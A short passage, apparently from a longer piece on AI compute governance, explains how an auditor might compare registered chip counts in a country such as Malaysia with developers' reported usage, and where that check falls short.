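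The auditor could then compare the two sets of figures. Suppose Malaysia registers 500,000 chips and the world's developers report using 420,000 there. The auditor would have to find out whether the other 80,000 were idle, used by small customers or doing work that somebody had failed to report. The comparison would not reveal a data centre missing from both lists, and it would depend on the cooperation of countries like Malaysia that might not be parties to the limit.
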